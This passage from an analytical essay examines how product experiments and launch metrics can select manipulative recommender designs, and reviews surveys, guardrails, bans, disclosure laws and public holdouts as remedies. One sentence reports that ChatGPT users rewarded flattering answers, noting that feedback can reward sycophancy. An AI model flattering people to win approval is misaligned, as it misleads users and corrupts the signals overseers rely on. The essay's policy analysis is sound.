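The definitions of intent that Carroll and colleagues review suggest that people who choose every launch don't necessarily intend everything the product does. One of these definitions, which the researcher Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law for AI systems, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it.

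A product team that launches a winning version clearly meets all four conditions for the gain in retention. It could have kept the old version, it measures retention, the experiment has shown that the new version causes the gain, and the company profits. But the team may not meet the conditions for the manipulation that produced the gain. If no one measures regret or deception, the team can't observe the manipulation or easily foresee it.

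This can change after the launch, once internal research or complaints reveal how a feature works. A team that then keeps the feature foresees its effect and has an alternative. A company that avoids finding out may lack intent in Ashton's sense, but it still fits Marcia Baron's description of a reckless manipulator. Responsibility is harder to assign when an effect builds up over 83 launches by a dozen teams and no single launch made a noticeable difference. It then seems to lie mainly with whoever chose the metric and decided what the tests would not measure.

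Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility. Most American state and federal laws on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence. Manipulating financial markets is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Heavy personalization also makes proof harder, because a company may be unable to monitor or reconstruct what each person saw. A launch record at least documents which versions the company compared and which result it preferred.

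### When the ranker already looks ahead

The contrast between selection and reinforcement learning matters less when a production system combines them, as YouTube's does. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a way to move existing recommenders from predicting immediate responses to reinforcement learning, a switch it calls costly and risky. It reduces the cost by using a company's existing models to simulate users for training. The method optimizes for satisfaction within a single session, so it rewards the recommender for influencing what people do next, but not for changing their habits over months.

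Pinterest has gone further in one respect, by explicitly rewarding recommendations after which people do something they did not do before. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a ranking system that balances immediate engagement against predicted rewards for what follows a recommendation, including deeper engagement in the session and the adoption of uses beyond a person's established interests. The new behavior might be a hobby or a habit the person would rather not have. A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and Pinterest deployed the system on several parts of its product.

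In such cases the outer loop selects the long-horizon learner itself. Teams test longer-term rewards, find that retention rises and launch them, so the myopia objection becomes weaker with each launch. Carroll and colleagues note the irony that platforms turned to long-term optimization partly to reduce clickbait, but it makes possible slow forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

Human review also catches less when a team launches a new reward, because the test measures only the effects of strategies the model has learned so far, and the model may learn others later.

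## What could stop experiments from selecting manipulative designs?

A company can weaken the selection of manipulative designs by changing what its tests measure, which designs may launch, or who makes the launch decision. Legislators can require some of these changes and can also make companies disclose their test results to outsiders. Most of these remedies depend on measuring harm, because a reviewer can hardly weigh an unmeasured harm against a gain in retention.

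### Asking people about what they saw

An item-level survey asks a user about one item in the feed, for example whether a post was worth their time. Platforms show it to a small random sample of people, which is an advantage over engagement data, where a minority of very active users produces most of the clicks and comments. A company then trains a model on the answers to predict how each user would answer about each item, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe used such surveys.

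Ranking formulas can also include quality scores, which come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or a simple rule. A team can use the same scores in launch decisions by comparing the average scores of what the two groups in a test saw.

These signals can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook also predicted which posts people would dismiss by clicking the small X in the corner. Using these predictions in ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%.

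The predictions are weak, though. On one platform, their correlation with people's actual answers is typically only about 0.2, so they account for about 4% of the variation. They can still help on average. Suppose a feed shows only the tenth of posts with the highest predicted answers, and everything is normally distributed. The predictions for those posts average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual answers average $0.2 \times 1.75 = 0.35$ standard deviations above it. But the prediction for a single person and post will often be wrong, so it offers little protection to someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills up with diet videos.

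Survey results also depend on the wording. People mostly give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. A company could instead pick a question on which its current feed does well. People also can't object to influence they don't notice. ChatGPT's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, so a survey may reward the influence it is supposed to detect.

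### Why well-being seldom moves in a test

Companies can also ask people about their satisfaction or well-being in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The number of answers needed in each group to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

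where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The last column below assumes that 5% of the people asked will answer.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People to ask per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |
| 0.0006 | 44 million | 870 million |

The last row applies to a single launch. If the 83 launches in the breeding example together lower well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, each one lowers it by about 0.0006, which no company could detect. A company could detect their combined effect with 6,300 answers on each side. Well-being surveys are therefore much more useful in a holdout than in a launch test. If a million people are in the holdout and 5% of them answer, a company can detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, as long as it collects far more answers from users outside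 the holdout.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a feed that favored "meaningful social interaction" with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect as small as 0.018 standard deviations. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a later six-month experiment in which new ranking algorithms changed polarization by 0.03 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being.

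Such results make it unlikely that these particular changes have large average effects. They don't rule out serious harm to a few people, because a change of 0.5 standard deviations in 2% of users moves the average by only 0.01 standard deviations. Narrower questions work better than questions about general well-being. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, although general well-being didn't measurably change. A team testing notifications at night could ask people whether their phone woke them.

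### Guardrails and the burden of proof

The strength of a guardrail metric depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company wants no launch to increase complaints by more than 0.1%, and its tests measure complaints with a standard error of 0.1%. Under a lenient rule, the company blocks a change only if the increase is statistically significant. A change that increases complaints by 0.15% would pass 68% of the time. Under a strict rule, the company launches a change only if the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.1%. A change with no effect on complaints would pass only 17% of the time.

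With four times as many users, the harmful change would pass the lenient rule 15% of the time and the harmless one would pass the strict rule 52% of the time. Teams therefore have a reason to measure harm badly under the lenient rule and well under the strict one, though the strict rule also slows down good work. A company faces the same choice when it writes guardrails for software agents.

Teams can also game a guardrail, much as they can game a surrogate index by sending notifications on day 7. If the guardrail counts how many people report a post, a redesign that hides the report button will improve the metric. A team can do this unintentionally if it tries twenty layouts and keeps the one with the fewest reports, because that may be the layout where the button is hardest to see. A team can also split a change that worsens the metric by 0.3% into four launches of 0.075%, each within the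 limit. A yearly limit on the total, checked against a holdout, would prevent this splitting but not the hiding of the report button.

Companies can also remove part of the incentive to manipulate users by reassigning them to versions daily, a form of context swapping, but the experiment then doesn't credit a version for building good habits either.

### What a launch reviewer can't see

Reviewers can consider things that no metric covers. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of experts, who agreed that launch decisions often depend on judgments about costs and benefits that aggregate metrics miss. But a reviewer usually sees one change at a time, and the average launch in the breeding example was only 0.26 standard deviations more manipulative than the average proposal.

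If reviewers recognized only extreme cases and rejected launches more than two standard deviations more manipulative than the average proposal, they would turn down three or four of the 83. The rest would still make the product about 13 standard deviations more manipulative, compared with 22 without review. If reviewers could instead compare all 83 and reject the 12 most manipulative, there would be no net increase. Moderate review can therefore work, but someone has to score the launches on a common scale and track the total across teams.

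Reviewers also need enough power to overrule a growth team, which the five teams that recommended private accounts for teenagers on Instagram lacked.

### Banning a class of design

A ban removes a design however well it tests. It also applies to competitors, so a company doesn't lose business to them by being the only one to give the design up. Minnesota enacted such a ban in 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* prohibits large social media platforms from using six "addictive interface features" in the accounts of children aged 15 or younger:

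- infinite scrolling
- feeds selected using the child's personal information
- notifications about new posts and responses
- videos that play automatically
- counts of likes and shares on the child's posts
- badges or awards for using the platform or being popular on it

A list like this can only include designs that someone has already noticed, while experiments keep finding new ones. For example, the act allows notifications about messages from other people, so an app could test prompts that get a child's friends to write more often.

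Arkansas's Act 901 prohibits platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can have certain harmful effects on users. Because the act bans effects instead of listed features, it covers designs nobody has thought of yet. A federal court blocked its enforcement in December 2025 in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), after a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the court found the act probably restricts too much protected speech.

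Companies don't always win these cases. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to grant Meta, TikTok and Google injunctions against the state's attorney general (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which is in force, prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. It also requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year and reduce them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) connects engagement-based ranking to several such risks, including problematic overuse. The largest platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. None of the 83 small launches would qualify, so only the yearly assessment could reveal their combined effect.

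### Asking for consent

The DETOUR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019, would have required large platforms to get users' informed consent before running behavioral experiments on them. Congress did not pass it.

People who are in hundreds of tests at once can't consider each one, so a company would probably ask for consent once, using a notice whose wording it had tested. If it asked fairly and few people agreed, its tests would cover only an unusual group of volunteers. A consent rule also wouldn't stop a company from launching the same design to everyone without a test, which would expose more people to it and teach the company less.

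### Minnesota's law on disclosing experiments

A former head of ranking at Instagram argues in Future's *Forget open source algorithms focus on experiments instead* that platforms should disclose their experiments, because experiments measure how a ranking algorithm affects people. Publishing the algorithm itself reveals little about those effects.

Since July 1, 2025, Minnesota's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) has required platforms to publicly describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. Platforms must also report how each version affected people's viewing of, or engagement with, three types of content: content that users consider high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Minnesota Statutes' *Enforcement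 Authority* (2024). An amended version that keeps the clause on experiments takes effect in July 2027.

If a platform ran 100,000 experiments a year, reading the descriptions at five minutes each would take over 8,000 hours. But in the breeding example, 1,000 tests were enough to reveal the correlation between manipulativeness and the metric, and reading a random sample of that size would take 83 hours. The larger problem is that the law doesn't require platforms to report effects on retention or which versions they launched. Outsiders could score the proposals for manipulativeness, but they often couldn't tell whether the manipulative ones won.

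NetChoice (2025) sued to block the law the day before it took effect. It argues that the law pressures platforms to curate speech as the state prefers, takes their trade secrets without compensation and requires data from far beyond Minnesota. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responds in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) that companies have tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". No judge had ruled on the case as of late April 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026).

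The objection that publishing test results would reveal trade secrets has some force. Most ideas fail their tests, so a competitor who could read the results would avoid spending money on the same failures. Publishing the results a year late would protect much of their commercial value and still let researchers check whether the tests were selecting manipulative designs.

### Public holdouts

In March 2025, experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research center, proposed that platforms run continuous holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and pay for independent audits. The institute's *Better Feeds* also calls on platforms to disclose the metrics they use to evaluate product teams. That disclosure would take little work and would show the public what the outer loop optimizes.

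The institute turned these ideas into legal text in its *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). The bill would require companies to test all changes to a recommender's design against a holdout and to publish, each year, their measures of "long-term user value" for the holdout and for everyone else. Users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), introduced in March, follows the model bill closely, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* (2026), filed in February, also includes long-term assessments. An Alabama bill includes the proposals on transparency and user control but not the holdouts, according to the institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions*.

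The text gives companies a lot of choice in what to measure. It excludes engagement data from the measures of long-term value but allows predicted survey answers. The prediction models often use engagement as an input, so a company could publish a number that mostly reflects clicks and has a correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers. Requiring real answers from a random sample would prevent this.

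Sample size is another problem. *SF 4380* defines users as people in Minnesota. If a platform has 3 million users there and keeps 1% of them in a holdout, a 5% response rate yields 1,500 answers. The smallest effect that sample could detect is 0.07 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect ranking changes usually have on well-being. The company would need a much bigger holdout or one that covers the whole country. The bill lets the state's commerce commissioner decide how holdouts are built, so the commissioner could require either.

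Holding users out of all changes would also deny them safety improvements. The model bill would let regulators exempt changes that reduce direct and immediate harm, but only if those changes don't increase engagement or revenue. This condition stops a company from exempting a profitable change by calling it a safety measure. It could also exclude real safety measures that increase engagement. For example, YouTube's lower ranking of tabloid-style videos eventually increased watch time.

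The requirement wouldn't slow down most launches, because everyone outside the holdout could get a change immediately. Sigerson and colleagues' experts thought at least some long experiments were worth the engineering work and withholding improvements from some users, although their aim was to make better business decisions, not to provide public accountability.

### Testing less in order to know less

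Disclosure and liability could also lead companies to avoid finding out about harm. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) notes that concerns about lawsuits already limit what platforms will test. A law like Arkansas's makes this worse, because a company that never studies a feature's effects can more easily deny that it knew about them.

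Companies are unlikely to give up A/B tests. They could escape Minnesota's law by testing on fewer than 1,000 people, but such tests are far too small to detect the gains companies care about. It would be much easier to keep measuring retention and stop asking people about quality, regret or well-being. The tests would then select designs as strongly as before, but companies would have less evidence of what they were selecting. A law that requires companies to measure certain harms, as the model bill does for long-term value, gives them less incentive to avoid this evidence than a law that only punishes them for what they know.

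Independent researchers can measure some outcomes that a company prefers not to measure. The 2024 paper describes a browser extension that reorders people's feeds while they browse, so researchers can run their own randomized tests of ranking without the platform's permission. However, the extension doesn't work in the phone app, and it can't show which designs the company tried and rejected.
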